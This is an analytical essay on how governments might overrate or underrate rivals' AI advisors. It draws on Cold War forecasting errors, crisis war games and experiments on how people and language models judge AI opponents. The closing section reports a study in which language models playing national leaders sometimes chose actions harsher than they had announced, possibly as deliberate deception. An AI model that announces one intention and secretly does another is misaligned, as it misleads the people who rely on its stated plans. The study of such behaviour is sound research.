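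One reason he gives is that the embarrassment of the missile gap pushed officials to the opposite extreme, much as some opinions of DeepSeek swung in January 2025. Belief in the missile gap may itself have been an overreaction, since in 1957 American analysts had been wrong about how soon the Soviets could test an ICBM. Another reason is that many Americans believed a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Moscow agreed. When the Soviet force stood at about that number in 1964 and 1965, McNamara and others concluded that the Soviets did not intend to catch up. Two years later the force had reached 570 missiles, and it kept growing. When construction paused, perhaps because of winter weather or the arrival of a new model, observers in Washington took the pause as evidence that the programme was ending.

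Wohlstetter's articles set off a long argument in the journal *Foreign Policy*, recounted in the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in *Apes on a Treadmill* (1975) that the superpowers were matching each other to no purpose, and that the United States should try restraint and see whether Moscow followed. His argument can hold even if Wohlstetter counted correctly. Congressman Les Aspin, who sat on the House intelligence committee and chaired its oversight subcommittee, judged the record of American forecasting to be mixed in *Debate Over U.S. Strategy: A Mixed Record* (1980).

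The count also has limits as evidence. The same office made all 51 predictions, year after year, about the same forces, so a single wrong assumption about Soviet aims could account for most of the misses. The tally begins in 1962, just after the missile gap proved false, so it leaves out the best-known overestimates. The predictions came from the secretary, a politician defending a budget. Wohlstetter chose his statements because their figures were precise and bore directly on what the Pentagon bought. The secretary had also assured readers, including Wohlstetter, that his high figures exceeded the highest in the national intelligence estimates, which would make those estimates lower still.

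Wohlstetter counted weapons and did not assess their quality. In the 1960s some American analysts mistook a new Soviet air-defence system, which they called the Tallinn line, for a missile defence. So American officials could underestimate how many missiles the Soviets would build and, in the same years, overestimate what Soviet engineers could do. The underestimates of missile numbers are a weak guide to how states might misjudge AI advisors, because a state cares less about how many copies of a system its rival has than about how good the system's advice is.

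Politically, exposing the underestimates encouraged the next overestimate. In 1976 the CIA's director let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet aims and forces. It was far more alarming than the agency's own, and much of it later proved exaggerated. The group noted that the Soviets had not deployed an effective acoustic system for finding American submarines, and suggested that they might have deployed another kind that nobody had detected. A government that knows its rival keeps its best AI models secret could reason the same way.

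The errors did not have a regular effect on spending either. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, but No "Race"*, gives two examples. McNamara decided against a large missile defence for American cities because the Soviet force was growing so fast that the defence seemed futile, so a larger threat produced less activity. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences partly because planners did not expect to face Soviet ICBMs before the late 1960s. Had they expected the missiles sooner, the defences would have looked like a waste. The same could happen with AI advisors. If A thought B's system would anticipate anything A tried, A might stop competing in that field, and if A thought the system was poor, it might spend heavily to exploit the weakness.

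### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the Soviet KGB, told his officers to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad received lists of things to check, such as whether lights burned late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. The KGB wanted to know what British hospitals paid for blood, because a rising price might mean that the hospitals expected casualties, but British donors were not paid.

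Gordievsky also said that he and his colleagues did not expect an attack, but sent alarming signs because officials in Moscow had asked for them. Those reports then seemed to confirm the officials' fears.

The KGB also had a computer model. The fullest public description is in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House. The model used some 40,000 military, economic and political factors to score Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. KGB specialists thought their country was safe at 60 to 70, and the panel understood that the score fell below that range in the 1980s. The model was a crude advisory AI. It turned a vague sense of decline into a number with a danger threshold, which is roughly how a state would come to see a window of vulnerability. How much weight the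 Soviet leadership gave the model is unknown.

Western governments knew little of this and mostly discounted what they heard. Soviet leaders were speaking publicly of a growing danger of war, but an American intelligence estimate concluded in May 1984 that they did not really expect one soon. The estimate attributed the talk to other aims, such as turning Western publics against new American missiles in Europe. In 1990 the panel judged the estimate too confident.

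If the panel was right, American analysts misjudged the quality of Soviet analysis as much as Soviet intentions. They knew that no attack was coming and found it hard to believe that a professional intelligence service could think otherwise. They overestimated the advice Soviet leaders were getting, and so mistook real fear for a tactic. A state makes the same mistake when it rates a rival's AI so highly that it reads the rival's blunders as deliberate.

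Historians still dispute how dangerous this was. They disagree mainly about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1990 panel concluded that the Soviets' worry about the exercise was real, and that the two sides may have come close to a catastrophe without the Americans realising it. It cited unusual military steps, including a higher state of alert for some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Nate Jones, who spent years getting the American records released, supports this view in *Able Archer 83* (2016).

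Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives from the former Soviet bloc. He finds that Warsaw Pact intelligence services had watched earlier exercises in the series and recognised this one as an exercise. He argues that RYAN was still largely a plan in 1983 and became a working system only later, so it could hardly have caused a panic that autumn. He considers raising the readiness of some aircraft a normal precaution during a large exercise.

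The disagreement persists partly because the two accounts rely on different evidence. The Americans had agents, intercepts and observations of Soviet units, which can show that aircraft went on alert but not why. Miles has documents from the intelligence services of Moscow's allies, and Moscow may not have told its allies everything. The records that would settle what the top Soviet leaders believed are mostly still closed. Both accounts may be partly right, since a leader can fear that his country is losing ground and still be able to tell an exercise from preparations for an attack.

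No attack followed. Soviet analysts had badly misread Reagan, and it helped that he found out. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike, and that this made him keener to talk to a Soviet leader in private.

### Secret allies

Single cases can't show whether hidden strength makes conflict more likely in general. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied the question statistically in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2016), using secret alliances. Hidden strength is hard to study because whatever hides it from a rival usually hides it from researchers too. Secret alliances are an exception because historians later found the treaties. If a third state has secretly promised to help B, B knows it would have an ally in a war, while A thinks B would fight alone.

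Bas and Schub worked out what bargaining theory predicts about such pacts, then used alliance records to show that states with secret support were more likely to end up in conflict. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises the result as a failure of bargaining when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent expects. This matches the case in which A makes a low offer because it thinks B's advisors are ordinary. Bas and Schub's study is also the best evidence that mutual optimism affects real disputes and not just models of them. Fearon had found no clear sign of this in diplomatic records, but a statistical test can detect an effect that leaders never wrote down.

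It is hard to tell whether secret alliances make war more likely, because states may sign them when they already expect to fight. In April 1866 Prussia made a secret treaty in which Italy promised to join a war against Austria if one began within three months. The war began in June. Austria may well have underrated its opponents, but Prussia had sought the treaty because it was already preparing to fight. In cases like this, a state gains hidden strength because war is already likely. Researchers can compare similar states and allow for known rivalries, but they cannot fully observe a government's private plans.

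A secret ally also differs from an AI advisor in two ways that probably matter. An ally can add a whole army to one side, while even an advisor's owner is unsure of its military value. And A may not know that a secret treaty exists, whereas it usually knows that B has some AI system and is unsure only how good it is. That uncertainty can make A cautious, but a treaty A doesn't know about cannot. The result therefore applies most directly to an advisory system whose existence B has concealed.

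### Why famous cases give no base rate

In several of these cases, observers believed what the rival advertised and missed what it hid. Americans believed Soviet cyberneticians, Japanese planners and Khrushchev, who all promised more than they could deliver. Germany underrated Britain's codebreaking, which Britain concealed. This pattern has exceptions, so states won't necessarily overrate AI advisors that a rival boasts about or underrate those it keeps secret. The Soviet missile silos of the 1960s were visible to satellites, but American forecasts were still too low because officials misunderstood what the Soviets wanted. In 1983 Soviet leaders openly said they feared war, and many in Washington did not believe them.

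More consistently, observers filled gaps in their information by assuming that the rival was like them. American analysts expected the Soviets to want American-style bombers, then to adopt an American idea of minimum deterrence, and later to share the American view of who threatened whom. German cryptologists had no codebreaking organisation like Bletchley Park and assumed that Britain had none either. A state that judges a rival's AI by how its own staff use AI would make the same mistake. It would overrate the rival if its own staff used AI better than the rival's staff did, and underrate the rival if they used it worse.

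None of these errors led a state to attack. They mostly led to research programmes, weapons and spending, and in the German case to losses in a war that had already begun. This is only mildly reassuring, because these cases were unlikely to lead to an attack anyway. Japan was an American ally in the 1980s, and the cases involving the Soviet Union date from a period when both superpowers had nuclear weapons and avoided fighting each other directly.

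The fame of these cases is also a poor measure of how common such errors are. Historians have no scandal to explain when an estimate was about right. An overestimate tends to come to light when the threat fails to appear, as happened with the missile gap within a few years. An underestimate may stay hidden for as long as the stronger side keeps its secret, and Britain kept its breaking of Enigma secret for about thirty years.

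Suppose, for example, that governments made 40 overestimates and 40 underestimates of their rivals' analysis. If half of the overestimates but only a tenth of the underestimates came to light, historians would know of 20 overestimates and 4 underestimates. They would wrongly conclude that governments overrate their rivals five times as often as they underrate them. The record can also overstate the share of underestimates. An underestimate that ends in a surprise attack, such as Japan's on Pearl Harbor, is studied closely, while a government that overrated a rival and quietly conceded too much may never learn of its mistake.

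Calculating a base rate would require a list of judgments drawn up before anyone knew which were wrong. Of the evidence here, only the 51 predictions Wohlstetter tallied come close, and even their result depends on the period covered. A tally that ended in 1961 would have suggested that American officials habitually overestimated the Soviet missile threat. His began in 1962 and suggested that they underestimated it. By the late 1970s, they were overestimating what the Soviet missile force could do. The direction of the error changed twice in about twenty years, even though the government, the rival and the type of weapon stayed the same.

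## Crisis games in which the rival's AI is known or unknown

Crisis games let researchers approximate an experiment that historians cannot run, such as repeating the Cuban Missile Crisis with an American government that thought Soviet computers were poor. Researchers put experienced people into the same invented crisis, tell two groups different things about the rival, and compare their decisions.

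### Green State and Purple State

*Algorithmic Stability* describes the game that bears most directly on AI advisors, which Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a rival, Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons and second-strike capability. The researchers invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones such as China.

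The players did not know that the researchers had scripted Purple's moves. Purple became more violent in each of the three rounds, whatever Green did.

The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims, and only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group learned how far, compared with Green, Purple had built AI into its armed forces, intelligence services and foreign policy. The uninformed group knew that Purple had such systems, but not how its leaders used them.

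The first round was a crisis without fighting. Players picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options each for diplomacy, information, military moves and economic pressure, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most severe).

In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. Players then chose a military response and said which part of Purple's "battle network" it should affect: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

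In the third round Purple attacked Green directly. It hit early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, bomber airfields and ports, destroyed a tenth of Green's air and naval forces, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again.

### Where knowledge made little difference

On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In the first round, both combined different kinds of pressure rather than relying on the military alone. Their responses were similar in average severity, and they chose similar targets in Purple's network.

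Players also rated how far each of their military responses might escalate the war, on a six-point scale that ran from no risk to a large nuclear attack on civilians. In the second round, both groups expected limited conventional retaliation. In the third, both saw a greater risk that Purple would use conventional weapons against Green's nuclear forces. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly in either round.

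CSIS takes these results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect. By a standard calculation, an experiment with about fifteen people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, with the average member of one group scoring above roughly 85 per cent of the other. Ignorance of Purple's AI could therefore have made players noticeably more aggressive without the tests detecting it.

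### Where the groups differed

The two groups' first-round choices were distributed differently, which the averages do not show. The informed group chose ten responses at the mildest level and the uninformed group chose four. At level 3, in the middle of the scale, the informed group made 14 choices (36 per cent of its total) and the uninformed group made 23 (60 per cent).

CSIS attributes this to what the players thought Purple could perceive. Informed players assumed that Purple's AI would pick up weak signals, so they could send mild ones while they looked for a way out. Uninformed players could not count on this and used stronger moves to probe Purple's abilities and resolve. If that is right, thinking highly of a rival's AI advisors can calm a crisis by making strong signals seem unnecessary, an effect the bargaining examples leave out.

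The samples are small, however. Judging from the percentages, one group made about 39 choices and the other about 38. Since 29 players choosing three responses each would have made 87 choices, the comparison seems to leave some players out. A simple test that treats each choice as independent suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as the one at level 3 about 3% of the time, and as large as the one at level 1 about 9% of the time. But the choices were not independent, because each player made several, and with six levels to compare, one may well show a gap by chance.

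The uninformed group put more weight on diplomacy in discussion. Its members wanted to ask Purple about its AI, directly or through intermediaries, because they thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's systems. They favoured mediation by a third country and moving ships and aircraft away from Purple. They also wanted more surveillance, to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread Green's intentions. Some feared Purple would notice the surveillance and deploy forces in response, but the group decided the information was worth the risk.

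This emphasis on diplomacy is somewhat surprising because the uninformed group made fewer mild choices, and the mildest options were mostly diplomatic and intelligence moves. These players may have preferred firmer kinds of diplomacy, or their choices may not have followed their discussion very closely.

Informed and uninformed players did not differ significantly in the targets they chose, but they gave different reasons. Informed players talked about confusing the AI applications that helped Purple's senior leaders analyse the crisis, hoping to slow Purple down and give people time to respond. Uninformed players leaned towards attacking weapons, because they could not judge what an attack on Purple's decision-making would do. Some worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave bad algorithms with old data and make their advice worse.

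When players knew about the rival's advisory AI, they began to think of it as a target. This gives state B a reason besides fear of countermeasures to hide a good advisor from state A.

The only statistically significant difference came in the third round, after Purple attacked Green. Informed players chose limited strikes on Purple's military. They said they were signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, and wanted to keep a way out of the war. Uninformed players chose a stronger conventional response but stayed below the nuclear threshold. They called this "escalating to de-escalate", meaning that a hard enough blow might persuade Purple to stop. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to use force to compensate for what the players did not know, and warns that states might escalate by accident when they test a rival's AI to learn about it.

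Purple had already bombed Green, and both groups of players thought they were at war. They differed over how hard to retaliate, and neither was launching a preventive attack. In the first round, while the two states were still at peace, Green's moves were not significantly more severe when its players did not know about Purple's AI.

### How much weight the result can bear

The third-round difference was one of at least six comparisons that CSIS made between the groups. Even if knowing about Purple's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

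The players also talked to each other, so one persuasive colonel arguing for a heavy attack on Purple could have swayed everyone in the uninformed room. His opinion would then have been counted many times. The evidence is therefore closer to a handful of group discussions than to 29 separate judgments.

The results are also hard to interpret because the informed group may have learned two things. At one point CSIS describes this group's condition as "known and balanced". If so, these players learned how capable Purple's AI was and also that it was no better than Green's. The uninformed players may have responded more forcefully because they feared that Purple was ahead, because they hoped that it was behind and would give way, or because they disliked not knowing. The first explanation would mean that overrating a rival's AI is dangerous, and the second that underrating it is. The experiment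 cannot show which of the three is correct.

It also cannot show whether players overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI advisors. Purple was a script and had no AI advisors, so there was nothing to check players' estimates against. In the game's story, Purple also used AI throughout its military, from sensors to weapons, so players who feared its AI may have been thinking of faster missiles rather than better advice to its leaders.

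The date of the games also matters, because ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier and few players can have had much experience of taking advice from a language model. Players today might assume a much more capable rival when the intelligence estimate is blank. CSIS calls for more players from outside the United States, a comparison of experts with the public, and games with more levels of AI, including a rival with none and one with more than Green.

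The third-round result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but a poor basis for predicting what a government would do.

### The International Crisis War Game

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams, that used cyber weapons instead of AI. They gave some teams a hidden advantage over a rival and told others that the rival had one over them. They held the game at universities and military and research institutions in the United States, online, and in Argentina, Norway and Thailand. About 71 per cent of the players were American.

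Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State. In the first scenario, the neighbouring Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region and declares that the region now belongs to it. In the second, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The two states are equally strong in every other respect.

The researchers randomly gave each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a cyber attack that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. A vulnerability meant that Other State had the same kind of attack against Our State. The researchers described both in nearly identical words and with the same doubts, such as how long the effect would last. They made the attack more powerful than any that a state is likely to have, so that if teams did not respond to it, the reason was unlikely to be that it was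 too weak.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and at most about ten teams (9 per cent) did in the second. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is therefore a difference of only a few teams. The contrast between teams with an exploit and teams without one is more convincing because it also appears in the figures for nuclear alert and in the teams' written plans.

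Those plans show how the exploit encouraged other kinds of attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the cyber exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with other means, such as air strikes, and four planned to use only other means. One team intended to disable the launch network, destroy Other State's nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

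Teams that had no exploit reacted in nearly the opposite way to knowing that they were vulnerable. About 60 per cent of their players in the first scenario, and 48 per cent in the second, said this knowledge made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. No team cited fear for its own network in its plan as a reason to strike first. But some teams passed launch authority down to local commanders or proposed to automate retaliation, so that a cyber attack could not disarm them. These measures made an accidental launch more likely.

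Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced confidence is more dangerous than uncertainty. Teams' use of the exploit is weak evidence of overconfidence, though, because the researchers had told them it would probably work, and no umpire ruled on whether it did. Better evidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario, despite a handout saying they had no access to Other State's network. Schneider's later essay, *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, adds that players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the exploit and attack the enemy's arsenal. She thinks wishful thinking led players to dismiss their doubts about a tool that seemed to offer a way out of a crisis with no good options.

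A team with only an exploit is in roughly the same position as A when it believes its advisors are better than B's, and a team with only a vulnerability is like A when it believes B's are better. The game's results fit the bargaining examples, in which a state that is confident in its own advisors makes low offers, which may lead to war, while a state that respects its rival's advisors makes concessions.

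The comparison is loose, however. An exploit is a weapon that may stop working at any moment, so its owner has a reason to hurry, while a better forecast of B's next move doesn't expire in the same way. Vulnerable teams also held back partly because they doubted that their missiles would launch. Excellent advisors in B's ministry would not stop A's missiles from launching, so A might not be as cautious.

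In the game, caution weakened as the crisis grew worse. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it, and teams that also had a vulnerability used theirs about half as often. In the second, 82 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it, compared with 92 per cent of teams with both. Several teams with both explained that they had to attack Other State's network because their own might already be compromised. A state's respect for its rival's AI may likewise restrain it early in a dispute, then push it to act once it expects to be attacked.

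Not knowing a rival's abilities had different effects in the two games. CSIS's uninformed players struck harder with conventional weapons, while the vulnerable teams in the larger game became more careful with nuclear ones. The same government could do both. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) still finds contradictory assumptions in the debate about when cyber operations make nuclear crises less stable, including whether uncertainty about vulnerabilities does so.

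### Games about the race for more powerful AI

Expecting a rival's AI to improve gives a state a preventive motive, but neither game tests how a state with that expectation would act. Two sets of RAND games come closer to testing this, but they are about artificial general intelligence rather than advisors.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who believed that moving first on AGI would bring an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The organisers did not assign these beliefs at random, so an existing inclination to act forcefully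 could have made some participants quicker to see a first-mover advantage.

RAND's newer game, Breakwater, deals directly with preventive action. RAND designed it to study when competitors in the AI race might use cyber attacks or military force to slow a rival down, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, April 2026) describes the game's purpose and offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. These are ideas to test and don't measure how often players attack.

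Breakwater's subject also limits what it could show about advisors. A player who attacks the rival's AI industry to stop the rival from reaching AGI first fears something much larger than better advice to the rival's leaders. Players also bring their existing views of the United States and China to the game. Using real countries makes it more realistic than Green and Purple, but if players do attack, it will be harder to tell how much AI influenced their decision.

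### A better test

A better experiment would replace the scripted rival with a second team of players, because players can misjudge a rival's advisors only if the rival has advisors. Teams A and B would bargain over the strait for several rounds, and either could propose terms, accept them or attack. Before each round, A would privately write down its next move and the least it would accept. B's AI advisor would then predict both.

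The researchers would make the system's forecasts right 80 per cent of the time in a randomly chosen half of the games, and 55 per cent of the time in the other half. To do this, they could show the system A's sealed plan and have it report the plan correctly at the chosen rate. B's players might ignore the advice, so the researchers would run trial games to check whether teams with the more accurate system got better results.

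A's belief about B's advisors has to vary separately from the truth. One way to do this is to give A a spy's report and say truthfully that the spy is right 70 per cent of the time. Lying to half the teams would be simpler, but players who suspect a lie may stop believing anything in their briefing. Suppose there are 200 games and B has the superior advisor in 100 of them. In about 70 of those 100, the spy will correctly report a superior advisor, and in about 30 the spy will wrongly report an ordinary one. Chance alone decides which teams get the wrong report. Comparing the 70 games with the 30 shows the effect of A's belief when B's advisor is the same, and comparing games with the same report but different advisors shows the effect of B's actual advisor.

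Bargaining theory predicts that attacks in such an experiment will be concentrated in games where B is superior but the spy reports that it is ordinary, because A will then offer less than B can get by fighting. If attacks are just as common when B is ordinary and A knows it, the cause is something else, perhaps that players enjoy bullying a weak opponent. The CSIS design cannot distinguish between these explanations because Purple makes the same moves in every game.

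To test the preventive motive, the game would also randomly vary what A teams learn about the future of B's advisor. Some would learn that B is about to install a much better one, some that the current one will improve by the same amount in small steps, and some that it will not change. If Powell's account of shifting power is right, early attacks should be most common when the improvement is sudden.

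None of this would show whether states tend to overrate or underrate their rivals' advisors, because the researchers would have decided what A heard. Testing that would require a separate set of A teams that receive no report on the advisor's quality, only the kind of evidence a government really has: model scores, contracts, speeches and B's behaviour in earlier disputes. These teams would estimate how often B's forecasts come true and how often their own advisor's do, so that the two can be compared. Their estimates would depend heavily on the evidence chosen. Company press releases would push them up and audits of failed software projects would push them down, so several people who do not know the system's true accuracy should each assemble a folder of evidence independently.

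The same questions could test Fearon's impression that a rival's firmness changes leaders' view of its resolve but hardly ever their view of its strength. If A's players rated B's resolve and the quality of B's advisors separately after every refusal, researchers could see which rating changed.

Much of the material for such a game already exists. The Hoover Institution has put online the International Crisis War Game's handbooks for each cabinet member, its response form and four versions of its player survey. Schneider's follow-up, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, is closer to the subject of advice. According to its catalogue entry, one set of treatments varied the structure of a state's early-warning network, which supplies leaders with information, and another varied cyber vulnerabilities in the nuclear platforms.

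The main obstacle is recruiting enough players. Suppose war breaks out in 20 per cent of games with one kind of report and 40 per cent with the other. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 80 games with each report, even if every B were superior. With two teams of four in each game, that makes 1,280 people, more than twice as many as played the International Crisis War Game. Researchers would need fewer people if each team faced several rivals in turn, or if they measured the size of A's offers as well as whether war broke out. They should also name one main comparison in advance, to avoid presenting a chance result among many as the main finding.

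A computer could also play B, which would halve the number of people needed. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which a bipartisan group played Washington in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Researchers could make such an agent better or worse. But the people playing A would be judging a machine that makes its own decisions, and they might treat it differently from a human cabinet that takes a machine's advice.

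## Experiments on how people and models judge an AI opponent

Economists and psychologists have studied how people play against machines, usually with students or online volunteers and a few pounds at stake. Their experiments can show whether people credit an AI opponent with more skill than it has, which the crisis games could not. But in most of them the AI makes its own choices, whereas state A would face ministers who receive an AI's advice and may ignore it.

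### A game that reveals what players expect

In the number-guessing game, which economists call the p-beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two thirds, wins. Suppose three players pick 60, 33 and 22. The average is 38.3 and two thirds of that is about 25.6, so the player who picked 22 wins.

The best choice depends on what the others will do. A player who expects them to pick at random expects an average of about 50 and should choose 33. If she thinks they will reason that far too, she should choose 22, and one more step takes her to 15. If everyone expects everyone else to continue like this without end, they all choose zero. (In a small group a player's own number also moves the average, which changes these figures slightly.)

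A low number therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason well. A high number is harder to interpret, because the player may expect little reasoning from the others or may not have reasoned very far herself. Comparing the same person's choices against two kinds of opponent removes much of this ambiguity.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) compared how 72 university students played against other students and against ChatGPT and Claude. They played in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against students and later against the models, and each chose a number. The average choice fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models. Half the students chose a lower number against the models, by an average of 18, while more than a third chose a higher one, by about 7. The number of students who chose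 zero rose from 3 to 11.

Six of those 11 cited skill, explaining that the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four others instead expected the models to cooperate, since players who all pick the same number share the prize.

Both models had picked 50 when the researchers gave them the same task two months earlier. The students who expected zero had greatly overrated them, but this mistake did not stop the students from winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50. If a player chooses zero, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A player who saw only that she had won could have concluded that she had judged the models correctly.

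The result is less solid than it looks from the averages. Students always played against the models last, so they may have chosen lower numbers because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, they played the version against other students first, when they had the least practice. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks to about four points and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros remains, but it isn't statistically significant either.

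### Models that expect other models to be rational

If A's staff used a language model to assess B's advisors, the assessment would also depend on how the model predicts AI systems will behave. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the guessing game. Each model played 50 times against each of three types of opponent, described as humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you".

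Of the 28 models, 21 clearly distinguished humans from AIs. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and zero against either kind of AI. Some older or smaller models made no distinction. GPT-3.5 typically guessed 50 whatever the opponent, and two small Claude models stuck to 33 and 22 respectively.

Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above people. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is thin, because average guesses were only about one point lower against models "like you" than against other AIs. A model might also have learned from its training text that computers play such games perfectly, which would produce the same guesses without any self-awareness.

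The models had no actual opponents, so Kim could not say whether their expectations were right, but his figures allow a rough check. The 28 models' average guesses against other AIs have a mean of about 8.6, so the winning number in a contest among them would have been about 6. The models that guessed zero had overrated the other models. The models did better against humans, because a guess of 20 is very close to two thirds of 29, the average guess of Barak and Costa-Gomes' students.

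Nearly half of Kim's models usually guessed zero against other AIs. Someone who believed in early 2024 that AI would play zero was wrong about ChatGPT and Claude, but the same belief would have been right about many of their successors by October 2025. A government that doesn't update its opinion of a rival's AI could likewise go from overestimating it to underestimating it.

### Treating an AI like anyone else, or worse

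People do not always adjust to an AI opponent. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) held three tournaments of the Colonel Blotto game, in which players secretly divide a budget between several contests and the player who puts more into a contest wins it. In this version, players divided 100 campaign trips between nine states. More than 200 people entered. They played only each other in the first tournament, faced a few language models as well in the second, and as many models as people in the third.

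The human players hardly changed their strategies from one tournament to the next, and they beat the models. The same division of trips won both tournaments. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treated the models much like human competitors. If so, people overrated the models, which played worse. But the tournaments are weaker evidence about beliefs than the guessing game, because Blotto players have no simple rule for adjusting to a cleverer opponent. The main prizes were signed popular-science books, so many entrants may not have bothered to prepare three strategies.

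Bargaining games are closer to the dispute over the strait. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split and leave out the third. All the players were human, but the researchers labelled some as AI. Players could not see their own labels. In mixed groups, those labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less. Players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The gap showed little sign of closing over ten rounds.

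In half of the conditions, the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person, which makes it more like an advisor. The gap there was about the same, 15 pence a round instead of 16, although the experiment could not rule out a modest difference.

In the earlier bargaining examples, A makes a low offer because it thinks B's advisors are ordinary. These players may have had another reason for offering little. A perfectly rational opponent accepts a small gain when the alternative is nothing, whereas a person may refuse out of pride, so someone who thinks highly of an AI's reasoning could offer it less. Godazgar and colleagues' results don't show whether players expected the AI to bargain differently or thought it deserved less.

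For states, this complicates the idea that respect for a rival's AI leads to generous offers. A might assume that B's cabinet, advised by excellent software, will calmly accept anything slightly better than war. If A then offers exactly that, B's ministers might be too angry to accept, especially if they think a machine drafted the terms. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,658 participants, people judged a low offer from a language model less appropriate than one from a person. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) also studied how people reacted when ChatGPT acted for one of two players, using five games about matters such as trust and cooperation. None of this work measures how capable people think the AI is.

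### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed its rival's credibility and forecast the rival's next action. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The models then saw what happened, so their judgments of one another can be checked against actual behavior over 329 turns.

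Payne scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with nuclear signalling starting at 125 and the use of battlefield nuclear weapons at 450. Claude's forecasts of its rivals' actions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The errors had no common direction. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts were too mild by 43 points and Gemini's too severe by 55, while Claude's had little bias either way.

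Opponents' ratings of a model's credibility followed its overall record fairly well. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced nearly three quarters of the time, and opponents rated each highly credible in about half of assessments. Gemini did what it had announced half the time, and opponents rated it highly credible in 21 per cent of assessments.

However, Claude's overall record hid a difference between low and middle levels of the scale. At low levels, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were harsher than announced. Opponents had these past moves in memory but did not adapt. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatches to Claude's "poor self-calibration", whereas Payne thinks they were deliberate. If he is right, GPT-5.2 mistook a tactic for incompetence, as A might if it thought B's advisors were poor. His reading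 relies heavily on the reasoning the models wrote down, which may not be what produced their moves.

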